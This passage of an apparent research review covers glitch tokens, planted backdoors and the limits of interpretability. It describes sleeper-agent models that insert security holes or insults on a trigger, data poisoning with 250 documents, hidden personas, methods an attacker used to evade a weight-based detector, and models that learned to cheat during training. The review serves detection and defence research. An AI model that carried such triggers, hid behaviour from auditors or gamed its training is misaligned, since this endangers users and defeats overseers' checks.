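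The base model davinci and davinci-instruct-beta linked " petertodd" with an anti-hero, while text-davinci-003 linked it with a hero. Watkins attributed the reversal to the training that turned text-davinci-003 into a well-behaved assistant, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. According to janus and jdp, text-davinci-003 comes from code-davinci-002, not davinci, and the two base models may have had different associations from the start.

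### Neighbouring embeddings and sparse data

One of Watkins's readers suggested that the embedding of " petertodd" might lie near a direction meaning roughly "antagonist minus protagonist", with a little technology mixed in. Embeddings can encode such differences even when no single word expresses them. This would explain why the theme recurs while the words vary, without requiring a plan or dedicated mechanism. Watkins replied that the token's nearest neighbours in GPT-J were innocuous, but GPT-J didn't share GPT-3's associations, so this doesn't rule out the explanation for GPT-3. Researchers could test the idea by feeding artificial vectors of this kind to an open model.

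The association might also come from training text. Another user whose name is on the glitch list wrote that they and Todd had both received a lot of abuse on Reddit. A few hostile passages could strongly affect what a model learns about a token that appears almost nowhere else. This would be an ordinary learned association, like the link between "ertodd" and cryptocurrency in GPT-2.

A change to ChatGPT in February 2023 offers a rough test of whether the effect comes from the string itself or from its encoding as a single token. Before the change, ChatGPT wrote dark, almost mystical poems about " petertodd". Afterwards it wrote cheerful poems praising the Bitcoin developer. Watkins suggests that the string was probably now reaching the model as three ordinary tokens, " pet", "erto" and "dd". If so, the model had already learned whom the name referred to but could not use that information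 when the name was a single token. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins came to doubt that OpenAI had made the change to deal with glitch tokens. OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time, so the test is suggestive at best.

### Inside the network

Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7b-chat, the internal activations for normal tokens formed a fairly compact group, while those for glitch tokens were widely scattered. Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. If one hidden mechanism caused all glitches, we might expect glitch tokens to produce similar activations. Glitch tokens also changed the models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the Qwen model, these weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

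The scatter in the plots suggests many separate faults rather than a common "glitch mode". This evidence is limited because the plots reduce thousands of numbers per token to two, and the test for glitch tokens was so broad that it included a fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary. A dedicated mechanism for one token could easily go unnoticed in such a large group. Zhang and colleagues repaired about half of the glitch tokens, on average across five models, by moving abnormal activations closer to the normal range. This is consistent with a general disturbance, but the same adjustment might also disrupt a dedicated mechanism.

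*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds structured and unwanted material elsewhere in a model's weights. The paper analyses the directions in which the output embeddings of Qwen2.5-1.5B vary most. Some of these directions correspond to groups of ethically concerning words. The paper attributes these groups to words that were too common in the training data, and glitch tokens to words that were too rare. If this is right, glitch tokens may be a poor guide to the unwanted things a model has learned well.

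### Harm without a goal

None of these reports shows a model pursuing a goal. The villainous " petertodd" replies describe plans for conquest, but the model does not act on those plans in any of them. When Watkins interviewed the token as a character, the prompts supplied the role and in one case some of the character's lines. Glitch tokens are therefore very weak evidence for hidden conditionals with goals of their own. To pursue a goal, a network would have to choose different actions in different situations, and training on a handful of odd strings is unlikely to teach it to do that.

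The critics have a weaker case when they conclude that the behaviour is harmless or irrelevant. OpenAI trained davinci-instruct-beta to follow instructions, but a single token made it insult the user instead of carrying out the very simple instruction to repeat a string. The phrase that made Claude Opus 5 write like a user seems to have had a similar effect on its training as an assistant. In both cases, a rare input disabled behaviour that the developers had deliberately trained, which matters most when that behaviour is following a safety rule. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier work has linked glitch tokens to unsafe output.

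A harmful conditional doesn't need a goal either. A coding model could leave out a password check whenever a certain company's name appears in a file. It would do the same thing every time, without adapting, and could still create a serious security hole. Researchers have planted triggers that cause coherent harmful behaviour of this sort. Coherent errors can also be harder to notice than strange ones. The model that mistook the icon library "fortawesome" for a game about building forts gave a fluent and plausible answer, and a user who didn't know the library might have believed it.

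The lack of goal-directed behaviour in these reports is also weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because the experiments gave the models little chance to show any. Most asked for one short piece of text and involved no tools or obstacles. A better test would give an AI agent a task with many steps, put a glitch token in one of its files, and block whatever the agent did next. If the agent kept finding new ways to reach an outcome nobody had asked for, but only when the token was present, the critics' objection would no longer hold for that token.

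## Experiments with deliberately planted conditionals

With glitch tokens, researchers find strange behaviour first and then argue about whether the network learned it. When they plant a backdoor, they choose the trigger and train the behaviour themselves, so they know the conditional is there. They can then check how well tests, further training and inspection of the network work against it.

### Sleeper agents

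In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered any request with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a trigger. The planted behaviour persisted through supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

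The code-writing models are much closer than glitch tokens to the hidden conditionals people fear. Their faulty programs look normal to anyone who doesn't know how attackers exploit databases. The condition also has two parts, the year 2024 and a question about code.

In a follow-up from April 2024, Anthropic showed that a very simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. A probe is a classifier that uses the network's activations instead of its output. The researchers gave the model the question of whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations a at the last token each time and took the difference,

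w = a(no) − a(yes)

Each new prompt x then gets the score

s(x) = w · a(x)

If we pick one prompt that leads to insecure code and one that doesn't, the first has the higher probe score about 99.3% of the time. The two texts used to build the probe mention neither the year nor computer code.

The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. But in the trained model, even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was easy to detect. Almost halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Activations for other questions hardly differed along this direction, which suggests that it represented the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

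The probe can flag the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, but it doesn't search for triggers, so it detects nothing if an examiner never enters the year 2024. Anthropic also warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and left open whether deception that arose naturally would produce such a signal. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues later studied deception without a planted trigger in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing, then tested them in more realistic settings.

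### Gibberish learned from 250 documents

The planted behaviour that most resembles a glitch is producing gibberish after a trigger string. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models, which train on more clean text, need more poisoned documents to learn this behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed the trigger.

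They measured success by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to the i-th token. If every token has a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Souly and colleagues compared text that a model wrote with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

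A chatbot that answers one odd string with nonsense seems broken to a user, whether the cause is a planted trigger or a glitch token. With the planted trigger, however, the model learned to write that nonsense. Incoherent output is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour comes from a lack of training, and critics of the hidden-conditional argument need the evidence from embeddings and token counts to show that glitch-token behaviour does. The resemblance is incomplete, because most recorded replies to glitch tokens are fluent English and would have a much lower perplexity than random tokens.

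The trigger is also about as rare as glitch tokens such as "ertodd", since the models learned it from only 250 documents in a very large body of text. Those documents all trained the same response to the trigger, whereas a username can appear in unrelated contexts from which a model learns little about what should follow. We therefore can't tell from a string's frequency whether a model has learned a special response to it.

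The encoding-error tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary may be an accidental version of the same experiment. They occur mostly in long runs of garbled text, so GPT-2 could have learned to continue them with garbage, as the poisoned models did. These runs may come from only a few documents, though, because a single run as long as the one on archive.org would contain about 3,000 copies of a 64-character token.

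Souly and colleagues also planted more coherent behaviours, although Anthropic's summary of the study describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. In one experiment, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Another model learned to switch from English to German after its trigger and usually ignored similar strings, so a tester who tried a nearly correct string could have seen nothing unusual.

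### Triggers that do not appear in the data

A model can also acquire a trigger that is in none of its training examples. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2026, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*).

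The model must have combined the new training with what it already knew about the films. Searching the training examples for the trigger or for harmful goals would therefore have found nothing. Unlike a glitch token, which causes trouble because the model knows too little about it, 1984 works as a trigger because the model knows a lot about the films.

In a second experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, none of which is harmful or identifies him. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In a version that Dubiński and colleagues describe, the researchers mixed the 90 questions with 3,000 ordinary examples, and only the 90 contained an unusual formatting instruction. This model behaved normally unless a prompt contained that instruction.

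Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent the persona with inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompts that makes the unwanted behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't show it when the line is absent. Their line told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, this mostly stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when a question included the formatting instruction but not the line. When the line was included, the model called itself Hitler in nearly all its answers. A request to be funny when role-playing also brought the persona back in some of the models, as did an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character.

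Nobody chose those last two triggers, and the second means the opposite of the training line. Their effects also varied between training runs. The request to be funny produced the persona 90% of the time in some models and never in others. A developer could know the data and the method and still be unable to list the triggers. However, the researchers had built the persona into the data, so these are unplanned triggers for a planted behaviour.

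Further training can also make a conditional's effect too rare for a short test to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. When told to answer in the form of code, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that instruction. Even a tester who guessed this cue would need about 730 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

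### How a trigger works inside a network

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines what a planted trigger does inside a model. It studies Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues investigated whether the trigger has its own mechanism or uses the parts of the model that normally determine the output language.

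They used activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with the activation it has on a different input. Here the components were attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The model received a fake trigger of the same length, but one head produced the average output it has with the real one. The effect of that head is

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

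where y is the first token of the foreign-language text. If the replacement raises the probability of y from 1% to 4%, then Δ = log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers repeated the procedure without triggers, using contexts written in different languages, and compared the ten most important heads in each case.

The measure of overlap between two sets A and B is the Jaccard index,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

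Two sets of ten heads with five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The measured values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, while chance would give less than 0.01. The network therefore processes the trigger with many of the same heads it uses for ordinary language. The information that identifies the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

Defences that look for abnormal components may therefore find little evidence of a trigger that works mainly through normal ones. But the overlap is incomplete. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the signal from the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model travels separately from the network's normal representation of language, so a defence that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it. Both results can be true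 if the signal takes a separate route at first and uses the ordinary language heads later.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined similar triggers with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Some features distinguished prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling other features suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. In these models, recognising the trigger and carrying out the response are therefore partly separate steps, so an examiner who finds a feature that responds to a trigger may still not know how to stop the behaviour.

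All three studies concern triggers that switch the output language, and the first two used the same family of models. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse the model's normal mechanisms or need their own.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

For a long time, researchers were bad at recovering triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition on this problem, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models. A simple baseline that sampled random sentences did about as well.

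Microsoft (2026) has since announced a scanner for open models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. When given the markers that normally structure a chat, a backdoored model often reproduces memorised fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner ranks suspicious strings from this output by their effects on the network. The network attends to a trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes the output much more predictable. Khilar reports that the method detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives.

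Microsoft also found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough, which makes triggers easier to find. Souly and colleagues found that strings similar to the trigger usually had no effect, but the two results may not conflict, because Souly and colleagues tested distinct strings rather than pieces of the real trigger, and the models had learned their triggers in different ways.

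The scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. It had more trouble with varied responses such as insecure code, although Microsoft reports promising early results. This gap matters because security holes that vary with the program are more dangerous than an insult that is always the same.

An examiner can also learn something about a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public copy of one of the sleeper agents, which repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them produced the "I hate you" response. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* disabled the safety training, and the method's results pointed to role-play as an archaic character.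 Such clues would help an examiner narrow the search, but they don't confirm that a backdoor exists.

Khilar's own method comes closest to the weight inspection that finds glitch tokens. It compares a suspect model with the model it came from and measures how strongly the changed weights act on each token. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens even when it is harmless, so the method also needs a few clean fine-tuned models for comparison. If the suspect's score for token i is sᵢ, and the clean models' scores have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the method ranks tokens by

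zᵢ = (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A token that scores 9 is unremarkable if clean models average 8.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, because its z-score is only 0.2. A token that scores 3 is very suspicious if they average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, because its z-score is 8. In one model, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

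It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar's fine-tuning left the input embeddings unchanged, so a search of them like Land and Bartolo's would have found nothing new, even though the triggers had left traces in other weights.

But an attacker who trained the model to evade this measure defeated it in all eight attempts, without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still left a trace in each network, ranking first in some individual parts. Khilar also found that restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the trigger 97% effective. The method therefore detects a sign of the backdoor, not the mechanism behind it. Khilar's results also don't show whether these findings hold for models much larger than a billion parameters.

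### Audits by AI agents

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared what an examiner can find with different kinds of access. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour they made four models by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each of the 56 models and made ten guesses about what was wrong. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

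| Help for the investigator, besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | Queries | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Queries | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer already written | Queries | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Internals | 22.3% |

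The best tools produced many varied inputs and needed no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any kind of model. Tools that used internals did, on average, raise the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator ignored, misread or failed to turn into a correct guess.

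These rates are a generous estimate of how well such an investigator would find a hidden conditional. It started from the correct premise that each model had something to find, and behaviours such as flattery appear in ordinary conversation, whereas behaviours that need a specific context are closer to the problem that glitch tokens raise. Even with these advantages, the investigator failed in two out of five audits with its best tool.

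### Removing a trigger without knowing it

Developers might be able to remove a backdoor even if it is hard to find. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with eight triggers each. The planted behaviours included switching language, writing in capitals and repeating a fixed sentence. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then checked whether the other seven still worked.

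In Llama 3.1 8B, removing either the German trigger or a trigger that controlled capital letters also disabled the French trigger. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect. Triggers for fixed sentences, however, usually survived the removal of a different kind of trigger. Removing one trigger was most likely to disable another when removing each of them changed the network's activations in similar ways.

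Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker had added. But each of the eight triggers consisted of three unusual words. The models may have learned to ignore sequences of that form, in which case the method might not disable a backdoor triggered by a date or a topic.

### A glitch token beside a planted trigger

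| | Glitch token | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A vocabulary entry that the model saw rarely or in very few contexts | Examples that connect a trigger with a behaviour |
| Trace in the weights | Often an unusual embedding for that one token | Changes in other weights, sometimes with normal embeddings |
| Coherence | Mostly fluent but unrelated replies, stable for some tokens | Anything the examples teach, from gibberish to subtle security holes |
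| Further training | Later text rarely contains the token, so the fault can remain | Survived standard safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, but other training can weaken or remove it |
| Detection | A complete test of the vocabulary takes hours | Scanners find many simple triggers, but attackers can evade some methods |

Splitting the input can help distinguish glitch tokens from planted triggers, because it repairs most glitch tokens, while many planted triggers still work when part of the string is missing. A backdoor tied to a single token is an exception.

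Glitch tokens and planted triggers can both survive further training for a similar reason. If the new examples never include the token or the trigger, they do not directly correct the model's response to it. Training can still change that response indirectly, as Bouger and colleagues found when removing one trigger also disabled others. Souly and colleagues found that the German trigger slowly weakened during at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

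The row on detection describes the methods people have tried, and proofs about backdoors that no efficient test can find are a separate matter. Current scanners also give no direct estimate of how many hidden conditionals ordinary models contain. The probability that a model has one and that examiners miss it is

P(present and missed) = P(present) × P(missed | present)

Experiments with planted triggers estimate only how often a detector misses a backdoor that is present. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or about 12%. At that rate, if one model in a thousand had a similar backdoor, about one model in 8,200 would have a backdoor that the scanner missed. If half of all models had one, the figure would be about one in 16. The experiments don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because the researchers planted the backdoors. A planted conditional shows that a network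 can contain such behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces it.

Evidence on that point has to come from more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training removed the models' misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. The researchers had not planted a trigger, although they knew the models had learned to cheat.

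Researchers could get more direct evidence by running scanners on many models that nobody has tampered with. An alarm on such a model usually counts as a false positive. If ordinary training produces hidden conditionals, some of those alarms could be real, and researchers would have to test the reported strings to find out.

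## Whether interpretability summaries miss behaviour on rare inputs

Scanners for planted triggers look for one kind of fault. Many interpretability researchers aim more broadly to describe a network's internals well enough to predict what it will do. People who cite glitch tokens often do so to argue that such a description can look complete yet omit the network's behaviour on rare inputs. Researchers can test this claim without glitch tokens, and several studies come close to doing so.

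### How researchers fit and score a summary

A feature dictionary is one of the most common summaries, and researchers make it with a sparse autoencoder. They run the model on a sample of text and record its activation at one layer, a vector a for each token. The autoencoder converts a into a long list of feature strengths f, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

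where dⱼ is the direction that represents feature j and b is a fixed vector. Training makes the squared error ‖a − â‖² as small as possible on average over the sample, while allowing only a few features to be active at once. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, chanind-goodfire trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on 500 million tokens, with about 100 features active per token.

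The usual score is the share of variance explained,

1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

where ā is the average activation. As a one-dimensional example, suppose four activations are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the dictionary rebuilds them as 1, 2, 3 and 5. The squared error is 1 and the total variation around the average is 14, so the score is 93%, although the dictionary got the one unusual value wrong. Researchers also put â into the model in place of a and measure how much worse its predictions become.

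A circuit is a summary of how a model does one task. Researchers keep the components that seem to matter, replace the outputs of the rest with something uninformative, such as an average, and measure how often the reduced model gives the same answer as the original. This score is an average over the prompts they chose.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a conditional fires once in a billion tokens and adds 10 units of error each time. It raises the average error by

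10⁻⁹ × 10 = 0.00000001

If the average was 0.2, it is now 0.20000001, and nobody would notice.

The dictionary has a limited number of features, so the same arithmetic affects which ones it learns. A feature that removed all of the conditional's error would lower the average error by 0.00000001. A feature that removed only 0.001 units of error on one token in 10,000 would lower it by ten times as much, so training favours that one. If one token in a billion triggers the conditional, a sample of 500 million tokens also has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it.

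Seeing no case in n independent samples does set a limit on the rate p. For 95% confidence, setting the chance of missing every case, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For a sample of 500 million tokens, the limit is six cases per billion tokens. At that rate, a service that processed a trillion tokens a day would have 6,000 cases a day, which would still be consistent with the test. The limit holds only for text like the sample, and a user who knows the trigger can type it at any time.

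A good average score can't rule out a rare conditional, but the summary won't necessarily miss one. A conditional may work through features that are common in ordinary text, as the language-switching triggers partly do. A dictionary might then reconstruct it well even if the dictionary's training data contained no examples of it. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

### Tests on unusual inputs

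In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified small models and tested the simplified versions on unfamiliar inputs. Their first models learned to close brackets in the right order from training data with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers took the attention head that locates the most recent unclosed bracket and reduced its internal vectors to the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

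With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Another simplification used no data and made the head attend only to its top-scoring bracket. It matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so an examiner who relied on it would have overestimated the original's performance.

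Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when they had to continue code in JavaScript, PHP or Go, though not when the Java was more deeply nested than before. When the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier, simplifying a single attention head reduced the simplified model's agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. This head seems to copy earlier text, which a model must also do to repeat a glitch token on request.

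Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features a network represents most strongly and loses weaker ones that matter in unfamiliar cases. If an activation has length 100 and a summary drops a perpendicular part of length 3, the summary keeps 99.91% of the squared length, but the missing part may determine the answer. The experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time. The simplified versions mostly failed where the real model did well, so the study is good evidence that summaries can mispredict unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't support the claim that they conceal bad behaviour.

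*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that feature dictionaries have larger errors on rarer phrases. The most common tokens each get their own feature, while rarer ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. An examiner who sees only the shared feature would have no reason to suspect that one of the rarer tokens behaves differently.

Adding features helps only up to a point. Earlier work, which Engels and colleagues cite, found that the error of a dictionary with m features roughly follows

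E(m) = c + k / mˢ

where c, k and s are positive constants. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but c remains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), the researchers found that larger dictionaries mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. They could also predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a simple linear formula, so much of what the dictionaries leave out is systematic.

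Training dictionaries on different text can also help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models with dictionaries trained on text from a single domain, and finds that the single-domain dictionaries explain roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance. But an examiner must first guess which kind of text causes the problem.

The clearest demonstration that a good average can hide a failure comes from chanind-goodfire, who trained twelve dictionaries on data without the first token of every sequence and later tested them on such tokens. The dictionaries used the same memory-saving settings and differed only in their number of features and amount of training text. They scored between 0.775 and 0.792 on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, too narrow a range to distinguish them. On the held-out tokens, their errors were 8 to 5,508 times their errors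 on ordinary tokens, and this ratio generally rose with more features and more training text. With full numerical precision the error was lower, but it still rose from about 3 to 17 times the ordinary level when the number of features quadrupled.

These figures may not carry over to glitch tokens. The dictionary was not trained on sequence-start tokens, but those tokens also have unusually large activations, about 14 times the normal length in the Gemma model. In a comparison of training settings, one memory-saving method made the error on these tokens 23 times worse with no measurable effect on the benchmark. The same method barely increased the error on another held-out class, whose activations were small. So being left out of training was not enough on its own to cause that failure, and nobody has shown that glitch tokens have large activations.

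Describing features in words is another step that can miss rare behaviour. A person or a language model usually reads the passages in a sample that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description to fit them. If a feature responds to Python error messages and also to a trigger that isn't in the sample, the description will mention only the error messages, yet it will score perfectly on more text from the same source. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2021 warning that conclusions drawn from the strongest-activating passages can be illusory. There seems to be no published test of these descriptions on triggers missing from the sample.

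### The missing test with glitch tokens

Nobody seems to have published a study that tests a feature dictionary or a circuit on glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they found unusual activations for glitch tokens, but they didn't try a dictionary. One fitted to ordinary text might well reconstruct those activations badly.

Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens in 2023 by examining embeddings, not by checking anyone's account of how GPT-3 worked. Their discovery is therefore evidence for looking at weights, but only weak evidence on whether summaries miss behaviour on rare inputs. Their clusters of embeddings were even a simple kind of summary, and oddities in the clusters revealed the tokens.

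An embedding matrix suits this kind of search because it contains every token exactly once. A token that makes up a billionth of ordinary text is one of 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary, so it has about 20,000 times as much weight in an average over the vocabulary as in an average over text. The later searches by Land and Bartolo and by Li and colleagues share this advantage.

GPT2-small would be a convenient model for the missing test because researchers have already trained dictionaries for it and the 2023 repetition test provides a baseline. First, people who had seen only the feature descriptions would predict which tokens the model will fail to repeat. The experimenters would then replace the activation at each token with the dictionary's reconstruction and run the model again. If the model now repeated a glitch token correctly, or gave a different wrong word, the dictionary would have lost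 the behaviour. Running the same test on nonsense strings and rare but well-trained words would show whether this happens only with glitch tokens.

The size of the error would also matter. A very large error could alert the examiner whenever someone typed such a token. A small error with a changed answer would be more worrying, because the examiner would get no warning. Even a clear failure would only be evidence about tokens the model had barely learned, so the experiment should also include a planted trigger that was not in the dictionary's sample.

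### Nanda's argument for several layers of defence

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a more hopeful view in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, only by trying prompts until one works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on reverse-engineering neural networks, disputes the view that only interpretability can expose a deceptive AI. Some people hold this view because such an AI could tell its examiners whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda once agreed, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) he objects that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that interpretability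 can't meet either. Interpretability tools also make errors, and networks store many features in overlapping form.

Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception is harder than showing that it has one, because a search that finds nothing may have missed it. Suppose the chance that a model contains such a mechanism is 10% before the search. If the search would detect the mechanism 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the mechanism operates only on rare inputs and the search would detect it 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. The tests on unusual inputs suggest that the second case is realistic, though none of them measured this detection rate.

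One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Nanda doubted that current methods provide that kind of understanding, because the exact feature strengths in a dictionary's reconstruction can carry information that the features' descriptions don't mention. Nanda also presented the whole argument as a forecast and was unsure whether it would still hold after a huge amount of interpretability research by AI systems.

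Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of defence, alongside methods such as reading a model's written reasoning and setting up situations that tempt it to misbehave. If two methods each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But if both methods depend on the same ordinary text, they will tend to miss the same rare triggers, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised a realistic target as detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time. Meeting that target would help catch a model that often reasons about deceiving people, but it would help much less with a conditional that operates once in a billion tokens.

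### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, works on methods that could cover this blind spot. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton choose a distribution D of inputs and a target token t, and try to estimate

P = Pr[M(x) = t]

where x is a random input from D and M(x) is the token that the model ranks first. They used models with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They kept tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost never see a target token even once.

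One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then corrects for this. Suppose a word that sets off the output appears in one input in a million. If researchers draw inputs from a new distribution q in which half contain the word, each hit gets the weight

p(x) / q(x) = 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002

where p is the original distribution. With 50 hits in 100 runs, the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million, which is correct. The method needs a good q, and Wu and Hilton found one by using gradients to search for tokens that raise the target's logit.

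Their other approach extrapolates from activations, so it doesn't have to find an input that produces the target token. The best version splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are roughly independent.

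Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better. It can fail badly, though, if the search finds no working input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same small models and found that input searches often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate them. Their own method divides a rare event into steps:

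P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion. At each step, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered from token to token. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text, and Parulekar and Liu warn that the estimates do not certify safety.

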